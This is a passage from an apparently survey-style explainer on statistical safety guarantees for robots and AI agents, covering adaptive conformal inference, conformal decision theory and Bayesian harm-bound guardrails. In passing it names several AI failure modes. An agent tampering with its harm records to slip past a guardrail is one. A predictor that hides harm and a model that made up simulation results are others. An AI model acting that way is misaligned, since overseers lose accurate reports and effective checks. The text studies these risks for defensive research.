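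Both papers by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead. The software tries a range of radii, records how much the paths or scores change between them, and takes the steepest change as the bound. The estimate can also fail, and engineers must add the probability of that failure to δ. It also needs its own assumptions, since people might react sharply at a distance between two tested ones.

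The more serious difficulty is that engineers can measure how pedestrians react to a small radius only by driving with one, before anyone knows whether it is safe. A simulator avoids the danger, but its pedestrians react as its designers expected. It can also replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions under two policies. The definition of β requires this comparison, which is impossible on a real street. There, engineers can compare only groups of pedestrians, and large individual changes may cancel out in the averages. For this reason, the weaker assumption in performative risk control suits field data better.

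A cautious team could reduce the radius from 2 m to 1.9 m, measure the new scores, and continue in small steps, which limit the harm if the bound is wrong. If the scores rise by clearly more than the allowance, the bound was wrong and the team should go back. Otherwise, the results support the bound only at the distances tried so far. Pedestrians who ignore a vehicle at 1.5 m may jump aside at 1 m, and measurements at larger distances cannot rule this out.

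### One episode or the whole process

Even with a correct bound, the theorems for vehicles cover only one update at a time, and each guarantee may fail with probability up to δ. At δ = 0.05, these probabilities can add up to 1 over 20 updates, so the theorems don't guarantee anything about all 20 together. Performative risk control avoids this by dividing δ among the largest number of steps it could take. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it uses keeps the risk within α.

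The same correction works for vehicles and makes the rule only slightly more conservative. With 1,000 runs per episode and α = 0.1, the rule in the planning paper uses the 939th smallest score as its threshold. Dividing δ by 20 changes this to the 955th. If the number of updates has no limit, engineers can give update j a share δ/(j(j + 1)), because these shares add up to δ. They must still fix the number of runs in each episode beforehand. The multi-agent paper leaves for future work guarantees that would let them choose this number as they go.

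The violation rate α is a bigger obstacle. Twenty episodes of 1,000 runs at α = 0.1 may contain 2,000 violations on average, even if every guarantee holds. Limiting the expected number to one would require α = 1/20,000. At δ = 0.05, even the exact binomial rule would then need about 60,000 calibration runs per update, three times as many as the whole process contains. The planning paper's simpler formula requires far more runs at small α. At α = 0.01, it requires 14,979, compared with 299 for the binomial rule.

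Finally, people may keep changing while the policy stays the same. The vehicle papers assume that the surroundings follow the same rule in every episode, so a pedestrian can react to the car during a run but can't learn from last month's runs. Performative risk control lets the population change with each new threshold, but its theorem assumes that the resulting population depends only on the current threshold, not on earlier ones or on how long the current one has been in use. Pedestrians who gradually discover that the vehicle always stops would break both assumptions, and a margin that was valid in the first week could be too small by the tenth even if the policy was never updated.

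## What can be guaranteed when the data may follow any sequence?

Every guarantee so far has needed some link between old data and new, such as exchangeability, known action probabilities or a limit on how strongly people react. Pedestrians who keep learning about a vehicle can break all of these links. Some methods give a guarantee for any sequence of data, but it covers the average over a long run, not the next case.

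### Wider after a miss, narrower after a success

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the error level itself move. At step t the method computes its threshold from recent scores in the usual way, but with a working level αₜ in place of the target α. Once the outcome is known, it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome. If it rises above 1, the set is empty.

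Suppose the warehouse robot uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in the paper's experiments. A miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next disc, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level holds steady when the robot misses one worker in ten.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of share price volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage over any two years of trading stayed within the range expected if each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing.

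### Why the average must come out right

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and the level must rise. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so an update that starts at or above 0 cannot take it below −γ. The same argument gives the upper limit, because the set is empty when the level is above 1, so it must miss and the level must fall.

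Second, adding up all the updates over T steps gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / γ, with t = T.

The right-hand side is bounded because both levels are. Dividing by T shows that the average error differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α and the starting level both at 0.1, this is 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. Most of that bound covers the case of too few misses. The number of misses can exceed αT by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21, however long the robot runs.

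| Steps | Largest deviation from 0.1 in the formula | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 10.2% |

This argument uses no probabilities. It counts hits and misses in a single sequence and assumes only that a set containing every possible outcome always hits and an empty set always misses. The sequence may come from a warehouse where conditions drift, a policy retrained every night, workers who change their habits after seeing how the robot drives, or an opponent who knows the algorithm. Engineers do not need the sensitivity limits from the previous section, but they do need to see the outcome of every prediction.

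### What an average leaves out

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) criticizes the whole approach because the right long-run coverage frequency ensures neither informative sets nor reliable coverage at any particular time. For example, a predictor can meet a 90% target exactly, without looking at any data, by outputting the set of all possible outcomes nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time.

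As with marginal coverage, the misses can all fall at one blind corner. If every tenth encounter takes place there, each miss lowers the level by as much as the nine easy encounters raise it, so the method never corrects the problem. Misses can also cluster in time after a sudden change. Starting from a level of 0.1, the robot can miss 23 workers in a row before its disc covers everything. A step size of 0.05 would cut that to three, but each hit or miss would then move the level ten times as far.

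These swings make some discs wider than necessary even when nothing has changed. If the robot had perfect 90% discs and 10,000 independent encounters, it would miss 1,000 workers on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and it would miss more than 1,021 in about a quarter of such runs. With adaptive conformal inference it never misses more than 1,021, so the method must widen some discs because of bad luck alone.

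Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* when this loss of accuracy can be avoided. If the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as √T, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. Under any tighter limit, every method must keep departing from the ideal sets, even if it knows the distribution.

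Their own method is blunt but reaches the best possible rate. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction until a miss would break the upper limit, and then outputs every possible value. When a success would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set to force a miss. For a robot, that would mean treating every position as free to raise its error count. A safety engineer doesn't need the lower limit and can keep only a strict cap on misses with little penalty, because when the two limits differ, the looser one determines how fast the penalty grows.

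Gui and colleagues also studied adaptive conformal inference with step sizes that shrink over time. Smaller steps reduce the swings but weaken the long-run limit. In simulations of 250,000 steps, this version produced sets further from the ideal than their method did under the same long-run guarantee, as their theory predicts.

Guaranteeing coverage does not ensure that the intervals are narrow. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) gives an example with a 50% coverage target, in which all values in the first half of the sequence lie between 0 and 0.001. In the second half, the values either spread out to fill the range from 0 to 1 or shrink to below 0.000001. If a method covers the early values and the data then shrink, its intervals were about a thousand times too wide. If it skips the early values, it must cover the later ones, and its intervals will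 be similarly too wide if the data spread out. Srinivas proves that any method whose coverage approaches the target on every sequence must sometimes use intervals far wider than the best fixed one. Methods that keep the width within a fixed multiple of that interval must miss several times as often as the target allows.

### Good coverage over shorter stretches

The average coverage could be right only because the method keeps swinging between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, attribute this objection to Bastani and colleagues and offer a method with a guarantee for shorter periods.

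The method runs several copies of the original algorithm, each with its own step size. The experiments used eight, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. The method weights each copy by how well its recent levels fitted the data, then uses the weighted average of the levels. Copies with small steps gain weight when conditions are calm, but after an abrupt change copies with large steps soon have most of the weight, because old performance has little effect on the weights.

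The theorem compares the working level with the ideal one, at which the set would miss with probability exactly α given the past. Over any window of N steps, the average squared difference is at most a constant times

√(log N / N) + √(average change in the ideal level per step).

This is a stronger kind of result because it limits errors in each window instead of letting one year compensate for another. It also needs stronger assumptions, because the bound translates into a statement about coverage only if the scores have a sufficiently smooth distribution. The constants are also large. For 500 steps with no drift, the full formula allows a typical error of about 1.2 in a level whose ideal value lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative at that length.

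The measured results were much better. In simulations where the size of the shifts changed abruptly, the method tracked the ideal level more closely than two competitors that gave more weight to old data, but it was slightly worse when conditions never changed. With its usual settings, the long-run average can also be a little off target, though Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in their examples.

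The guarantee is also weak when actions affect later data. The method simplifies an algorithm designed for control problems, leaving out the part that accounted for the effect of actions on later states. The theorem's comparison therefore evaluates every level on the data that actually arrived. If a narrow disc makes workers move more erratically an hour later, the comparison does not count that as an effect of the disc.

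*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes another method, by Bhatnagar and colleagues, as guaranteeing coverage over windows of every length at once. But Gui and colleagues point out that the method bounds regret, meaning how much worse its losses are than those of the best choice in hindsight, and that low regret does not by itself imply good coverage.

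### Adjusting decisions instead of sets

A robot can waste a lot of effort on prediction errors that do not matter. If it mispredicts someone on the far side of the hall, adaptive conformal inference widens the regions around everybody, including the people in its way. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to decisions:

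λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − ℓₜ).

Here λ measures how boldly the agent acts (for example, its speed), ℓₜ is its latest loss (between 0 and 1), and η is the step size. The agent acts more boldly after low losses and more carefully after high ones.

The sum of the updates again gives the average loss, but the proof needs something to stop λ from falling forever. With prediction sets, the set containing everything does this. For decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues assume a fallback: some level λ_safe such that, if the agent stays at or below it for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens around it. The average loss after t steps is then at most

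α + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t, for t of at least K.

Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 m/s with η = 0.05, and that ten steps at 0.2 m/s or less always bring the average loss within the target. The extra term is (0.3/0.05 + 10)/t = 16/t, or 0.016 after 1,000 steps.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot crossing a busy part of the Stanford campus, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The robot crossed in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for a planner that steered around adaptive prediction sets. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot had no collisions at the three larger step sizes. At the smallest, it collided even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 m.

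The same test shows why the assumption of a safe fallback may not hold. When the prediction sets became so large that the other planner had no route left, its robot stood still, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The pedestrians were recorded, so they could not step aside. If standing still does not reliably lower the loss, more caution may not help and the theorem no longer applies.

The fallback is more plausible on an assembly line, where slowing the conveyor belt reduces a robot arm's failed grasps. In 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 steps, the method kept the average failure rate within its 5% limit and did as well as a controller that knew the right speed in advance. In simulated share trading, it stayed within a yearly loss limit of 25% with both good and bad forecasts. The theory doesn't guarantee a profit, and other strategies earned more when the forecasts were bad.

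Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, used the method to tighten or loosen a robot's collision-avoidance rule. The loss measured how much laxer the rule was with predicted movements than it would have been with the true ones. In one campus scene, the average loss was within about 0.015 of its target at all five settings, but the number of video frames with a collision was 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 as the target became more permissive. In a second scene, adaptation reduced these frames from 13 to between 2 and 6, with a target that was meant to be stricter than the true rule. The method controls the average loss, but the collisions depended on when the errors occurred, and Huriot and Sibai state that their approach does not guarantee collision avoidance.

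### When most outcomes stay unknown

A robot that predicts a worker's movements can later see where the worker went, but a filter that sorts requests to a language model by risk usually doesn't learn whether it was right unless someone pays a human to check. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study an extreme version of this problem. In each round, the system either outputs a prediction set or asks for the correct label, and it never learns whether a set it output contained the correct label.

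Their method chooses from a fixed list of M thresholds:

1. With a small probability, ask for the label and output no set.
2. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record, and output its set.
3. After each query, work out how every threshold on the list would have done in that round. Scale up the result to represent the rounds without a query, and update the records.

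A threshold earns nothing if its set misses the label. If the set contains the label, it earns slightly more the tighter it is. Over T rounds, the method queries a share 1/∛T of them on average, and its expected coverage is at least

1 − α − (2√(ln M) + 1)/∛T,

even though each query counts as a miss.

This guarantee is much weaker than full feedback allows. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the method queries 4.6% of the labels and the last term is 0.22, so with a 90% target it guarantees only 68% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference with every label would guarantee 89.8%. After a million rounds, the first method's shortfall from the target drops to about 5 percentage points.

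The theorem also requires the whole data sequence to be fixed in advance. An attacker may design the sequence with full knowledge of the classifier and the algorithm, but may not change it in response to what the system does. The guarantee therefore does not cover users who rewrite a request after the system refuses it, although adaptive conformal inference would cover them if every label were available.

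Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts from 14 classes, 13 for kinds of risk and one for safe requests. Their classifier had been trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade it. On the 6,404 rewritten prompts, with a 75% target and 64 thresholds, the sets contained 2.99 classes on average and coverage was 72.1%. The theorem guarantees only about 48% coverage under these conditions. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets for the same coverage, but the difference was modest given that the new method received only about 5% of the labels.

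A set of three classes may still not determine what the filter should do, particularly if one of them is "safe". Someone must then block the request, let it through or pass it on, and the coverage guarantee provides no error rate for that choice.

### A failure that happens only once

All these methods learn from their errors, so they work only if the agent can continue after an error. The update after a miss helps only at later steps, and the average miss rate meets its target because later successes make up for earlier misses. If a robot falls down a stairwell or an agent deletes the only copy of a database, there may be no later steps.

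Setting the target miss rate to zero does not solve the problem. With α = 0, a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, adaptive conformal inference can still miss 21 times before its sets permanently contain everything. Starting with such sets would avoid the misses, but the robot would never move.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that theories of learning from experience assume every mistake can be repaired when they require only that the average error approach zero. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1/√T in each of T steps. The average risk approaches zero as T grows, but at 10,000 steps the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, effectively zero. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1%, the risk per step would have to average about one in a million.

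One approach multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its chance of avoiding it throughout, then compares the result with that of a mentor whom the agent can ask for help. The aim is for the difference between the two to approach zero while the agent asks less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea: the agent follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks for help when the situation is unlike any relevant one it has asked about before.

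Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, an agent must in the worst case either keep asking the mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, and if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For some of these classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on particular cases.

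The agent learns only from the mentor's choices, so it never has to observe a catastrophe or its probability. But the guarantee requires the similarity condition, an assumption about the world of a kind that adaptive conformal inference doesn't need. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, the agent's chance can approach 5% too.

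## What does a Bayesian bound on the probability of harm guarantee?

When even one catastrophe is unacceptable, an agent's actions need to be checked before it takes them. One option is to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call this check a guardrail and make the estimate with Bayesian inference.

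The calculation starts with a set of theories about how the world works and a prior probability for each. Each new observation multiplies a theory's probability by the probability the theory assigned to that observation. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to the proposed action, and the remaining problem is how to combine these probabilities of harm into one number.

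### Why averaging can understate the risk

The obvious way to estimate the probability of harm is to average the probabilities given by each theory, weighted by the posterior. Suppose a warehouse robot wants to squeeze past a stack of crates. One theory, with 99% of the posterior, is that the crates are strapped down and squeezing past causes harm 0.1% of the time. The other, with 1%, is that they are loose and squeezing past causes harm 60% of the time. The average is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 0.7%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% allows the move.

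The average is correct across many warehouses. If 1% of them have loose crates, about 0.7% of such manoeuvres cause harm. But the robot works in only one warehouse. If its crates are loose, the true risk is 60%, and the robot may take that risk at every stack.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote fails when the correct expert is outvoted. Acting on the most pessimistic expert's estimate is always safe, but a large committee will usually include someone who predicts disaster whatever the agent does. The paper's bounds therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data.

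### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, and that a finite or countable set of theories contains the true one. It also assumes that the theories all make different predictions about the observations and that the true theory has a positive prior probability. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate, which is called posterior consistency. After some number of observations, the true theory therefore stays the most probable one.

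The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. For the crates, the products are 0.00099 for "strapped" and 0.006 for "loose", so the bound is 60% and the robot must find another route.

The proof takes one line. Write P for the posterior and h for the harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

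P(true) × h(picked) ≥ P(picked) × h(picked) ≥ P(true) × h(true),

where the second step holds because the picked theory has the largest product. Dividing by P(true) shows that the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The weakness is the phrase "after some number of observations". The theorem does not give that number, and nobody can tell from the data whether they have passed it. If the true violation rate is 2% and a rival theory predicts 1%, evidence for the true theory grows slowly. If the true theory starts with a prior of 1% and the rival with 99%, it takes about 1,170 observations, on average, for the two to become equally probable.

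### Dependent data

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so the second result does not assume independence. It gives a lower bound on the true theory's posterior that holds at all times, but it does not claim that the true theory eventually dominates the posterior.

The inverse of that posterior, 1/P(true), is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation is never higher than its current value. Each observation multiplies it by m/q, where q is the probability that the true theory assigns to the observation and m is the average of the probabilities that all the theories assign to it, weighted by the current posterior. Since the observation occurs with probability q, the expected multiplier is the sum of q × m/q over all possible observations. This equals the sum of m, which cannot exceed 1.

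For example, suppose workers cross in front of the robot in 20% of encounters, as the true theory predicts, while a rival theory predicts 60%. Each theory has a posterior of 50%, so the inverse of the true theory's posterior is 2. If a worker crosses, the true theory's posterior falls to 25% and its inverse rises to 4. If no worker crosses, the true theory's posterior rises to about 67% and its inverse falls to 1.5. The expected value of the inverse is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before the encounter.

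Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in betting tests, now applies to the inverse of the true theory's posterior. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, this inverse starts at 100, and the probability that it ever reaches 100/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the inverse stays below 2,000 forever with probability at least 95%, so the posterior stays above 0.0005. In general, the posterior stays above δ times the prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

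Improving this limit requires further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, while a rival theory gives it probability 1. After that, the two theories make identical predictions. With the same prior and δ, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.000505 at the first step and stays there.

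### The worst plausible theory

The guardrail can now keep every theory that might be the true one by ranking the theories from highest to lowest posterior and applying a chosen cutoff κ. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least κ times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. This sum is at most 1, so the plausible set includes every theory with a posterior of at least κ.

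If κ is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true one. For example, κ = 0.0004 is small enough when the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.

The bound holds simultaneously for every moment and every possible action, so an agent can search through thousands of actions for one that passes, without the selection bias that invalidates many tests of policies. The proof also does not require a stable environment. Workers may adapt to the robot and the policy may change every night, as long as one of the theories correctly describes how these changes happen.

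Suppose misleading observations have pushed the posterior of "loose" in the crates example down to 0.1%. (If the crates really are loose, the chance of this ever happening is at most 10%.) The products are now 0.0010 for "strapped" and 0.0006 for "loose", so the independent-data rule gives a bound of 0.1%. Under the dependent-data rule with κ = 0.0004, "loose" is still plausible, so the bound stays at 60%.

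The paper also has a simpler bound, which is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the numbers above, this division multiplies the product by 2,000. If a theory has nearly all the posterior and a harm probability of 0.1%, the bound is about 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

As with other guarantees for single steps, the risks add up over a run. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 actions, a designer who uses the union bound must set the limit at 0.001% per action, and then add δ to the total for the chance that the harm bound fails.

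### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among 10 actions, each of which has a random subset of 10 possible features. An action earns one point for each of its features that is on a hidden list, plus random noise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, but there may be fewer distinct theories because some lists can make identical predictions. The agent starts by giving every list equal probability and updates these probabilities after each reward. It usually prefers actions with higher expected rewards.

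If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold at the best action's mean reward, averaged over episodes. An action with that mean causes an explosion half the time, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every action.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several limits on the probability of harm:

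| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True harm probability (impossible in practice) | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones, usually less reward than with the true probability |
| Worst plausible theory, κ near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it rejected almost every action |
| Worst plausible theory, κ near 1 | Frequent deaths, with more reward until early deaths cut it short |
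| Independent-data rule | About as cautious as the worst plausible theory with a low κ |

With intermediate values of κ, the worst-plausible-theory guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. But the theorem does not cover most of that range. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is 1 − 1,024κ. A 95% guarantee requires κ below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee.

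The test also favours averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average was calibrated by design. Designers of a real guardrail cannot be sure that their prior matches the true distribution, and the experiment does not show how the two approaches compare when the prior is poor.

In a separate test without deaths or rejections, the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. This overall rate was misleading for large κ, because the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, and the good result came from less dangerous actions.

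### If the true theory is missing

All these results require the true theory to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories that give heads a probability of, say, 60% and 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong theories. Chance determines which theory is favoured, and the favoured theory will keep switching forever as the flips continue.

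If heads stands for a collision, the guardrail can assign almost all its probability to a 40% risk when the true risk is 50%. No realistic κ would then keep the 60% theory in the plausible set.

With independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. But if harm is rare, it has little effect on overall accuracy, so a theory can predict ordinary movements through the warehouse better than the other theories do and still be badly wrong about collisions.

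The true theory must also have positive prior probability, but no prior can give positive probability to every theory in a continuous range. If a collision rate could be any number between 0 and 1 and the prior is uniform, each exact rate has prior probability zero, so the dependent-data bound gives no guarantee. Posteriors often converge for smooth families of theories too, but proving this requires different theorems.

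A very broad set of theories is more likely to contain the truth, but it gives the true theory a tiny prior. Suppose each theory is a computer program whose prior halves with each extra bit of length. If the true program is 100 bits long, about the length of 12 characters of text, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At δ = 0.05, κ must then be below 4 × 10⁻³². Any pessimistic program with a posterior above that cutoff can block an action. Designers do not know the true theory's prior, so they must guess a lower limit for it before choosing κ.

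Some vetoes may be permanent. In the crate example, four safe passes would lower the posterior probability of "loose" below 0.0004, but the guardrail does not let the robot make them. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a photograph of the straps or a person who moves past the crates first. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

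### Errors in the posterior and in the record of harm

The theorems also assume an exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part.

The usual proposal is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data. The method would therefore improve as computers do, which is unusual for a safety method. However, more computing power cannot add a missing theory or correct a poor prior.

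Small errors matter here because the true theory may itself have a small posterior. If that posterior has fallen to 0.0005 and the network's estimate is 0.0003, a cutoff of 0.0004 excludes the true theory and the bound can fail. Finding the plausible set is also much harder than approximating the posterior. An agent that searches for high-reward actions may also find those whose risk the network underestimates.

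The guarantee also assumes that the data record harm correctly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions and data cannot separate them. If a collision goes unrecorded, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong about harm. With a small enough κ, both theories stay in the plausible set until the first such failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but the guarantee no longer applies after an attempt succeeds.

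### Safe tuning with Gaussian processes

Engineers already use a different Bayesian method to tune robots. Suppose they want the fastest controller setting that keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from people. They do not know how this distance depends on the setting, and every test must be safe.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two settings are related, so a test at one setting is also evidence about its neighbours. After some tests, the posterior gives each setting a mean and a standard deviation for the clearance. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, starts from settings known to be safe. It then tests only settings where a lower limit, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, is above the safety threshold. Each test reduces uncertainty about nearby settings and can enlarge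 the safe region.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the estimated safe region is safe. The proof assumes limited noise, a safe starting point and a limit B on the function's norm in the space defined by the kernel. Roughly, this norm is large if the function changes more, or more abruptly, than one would expect from the kernel. The guarantee covers every function within the limit, even one chosen by an adversary, so the function need not be a typical draw from the prior, although the calculation uses a Bayesian posterior.

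Without noise, the right multiple of the standard deviation is B, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023). If the mean clearance at a new setting is 0.9 m and the standard deviation is 0.1 m, B = 2 gives a lower limit of 0.7 m, which allows the test, while B = 5 gives 0.4 m, which forbids it. The safety of the test therefore depends on B, which engineers must supply in advance.

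Practitioners usually cannot determine B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that no way currently exists to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and cites experiments in which too small a value led to significant safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that working versions of these algorithms typically replace the theoretical multiple with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Its alternative assumes a limit on how steeply the function can change, which is easier to relate to a physical system.

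*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that, with high probability, such an estimate is high enough in every round. The proof assumes that the real function and a set of randomly generated ones are samples from the same probability space, which is hard to check for a single robot.

The kernel can also be wrong. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a simple quadratic function. The RBF kernel's predictions explained about 91% of the variance, but its uncertainty ranges contained only about 34% of the true values. Another common kernel predicted less accurately, but its ranges contained 74.5%. An engineer who looked only at prediction error would have picked the RBF kernel, the less safe of the two.

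*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The paper assumes a known norm limit and a safe start.

### Attempts at a larger scale

The most ambitious plan to extend Bayesian guardrails beyond small problems is Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as a guardrail for other AI systems. The paper acknowledges that the probability of harm given a premise is undefined if the premise has probability zero. The guardrail would therefore reject questions with extremely improbable premises.

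*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in detail. A neural network would learn to approximate the posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish established facts, such as direct measurements, from records that somebody made a claim. The paper specifies what this data preparation must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it.

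Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm, which is a different danger from the one the 2024 bounds address. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and the second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If these were one in a million and 1,000, the bound would be 0.1%. The argument that both numbers are small depends partly on a rule that training must never reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

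The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it measures safety relative to the posterior instead of the truth. The design also assumes that the set of models contains at least one correct model and that every model has a positive prior. It relies on conservative margins to allow for approximation errors.

The guardrail in this design uses the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. For the crates, a perfect predictor would give 0.7%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would let the robot proceed. The margins allow for the network's error in approximating the posterior, but not for the possibility that the true theory is in the minority. That possibility was the reason for the worst-case bound in 2024.

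Existing language models have become much better at calculating Bayesian posteriors. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probabilities for eight possible classes. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian method did, but with reasoning they came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the Bayesian method when it could.

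This removes part of the computational obstacle for problems where someone has already written down the theories. It is weaker evidence about guardrails, because the test's measure of error gives little weight to improbable theories. If a model estimated the true theory's posterior probability as 0.000001 instead of 0.0005, the measure would rise by only about 0.003, but the theory would drop out of the plausible set.

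*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether each of seven models gives probabilities that are consistent with each other. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, and also the probabilities needed to calculate it from possible hidden causes. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and by considerably more for some others. Within every model, larger differences were associated with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat a large difference as a warning sign.

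Consistent answers can still be wrong. Measured in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. Potash also kept the true probabilities of the events and hidden causes between 10% and 90%, whereas a guardrail for serious harm must distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

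## How do Bayesian and distribution-free guarantees compare, and can they be combined?

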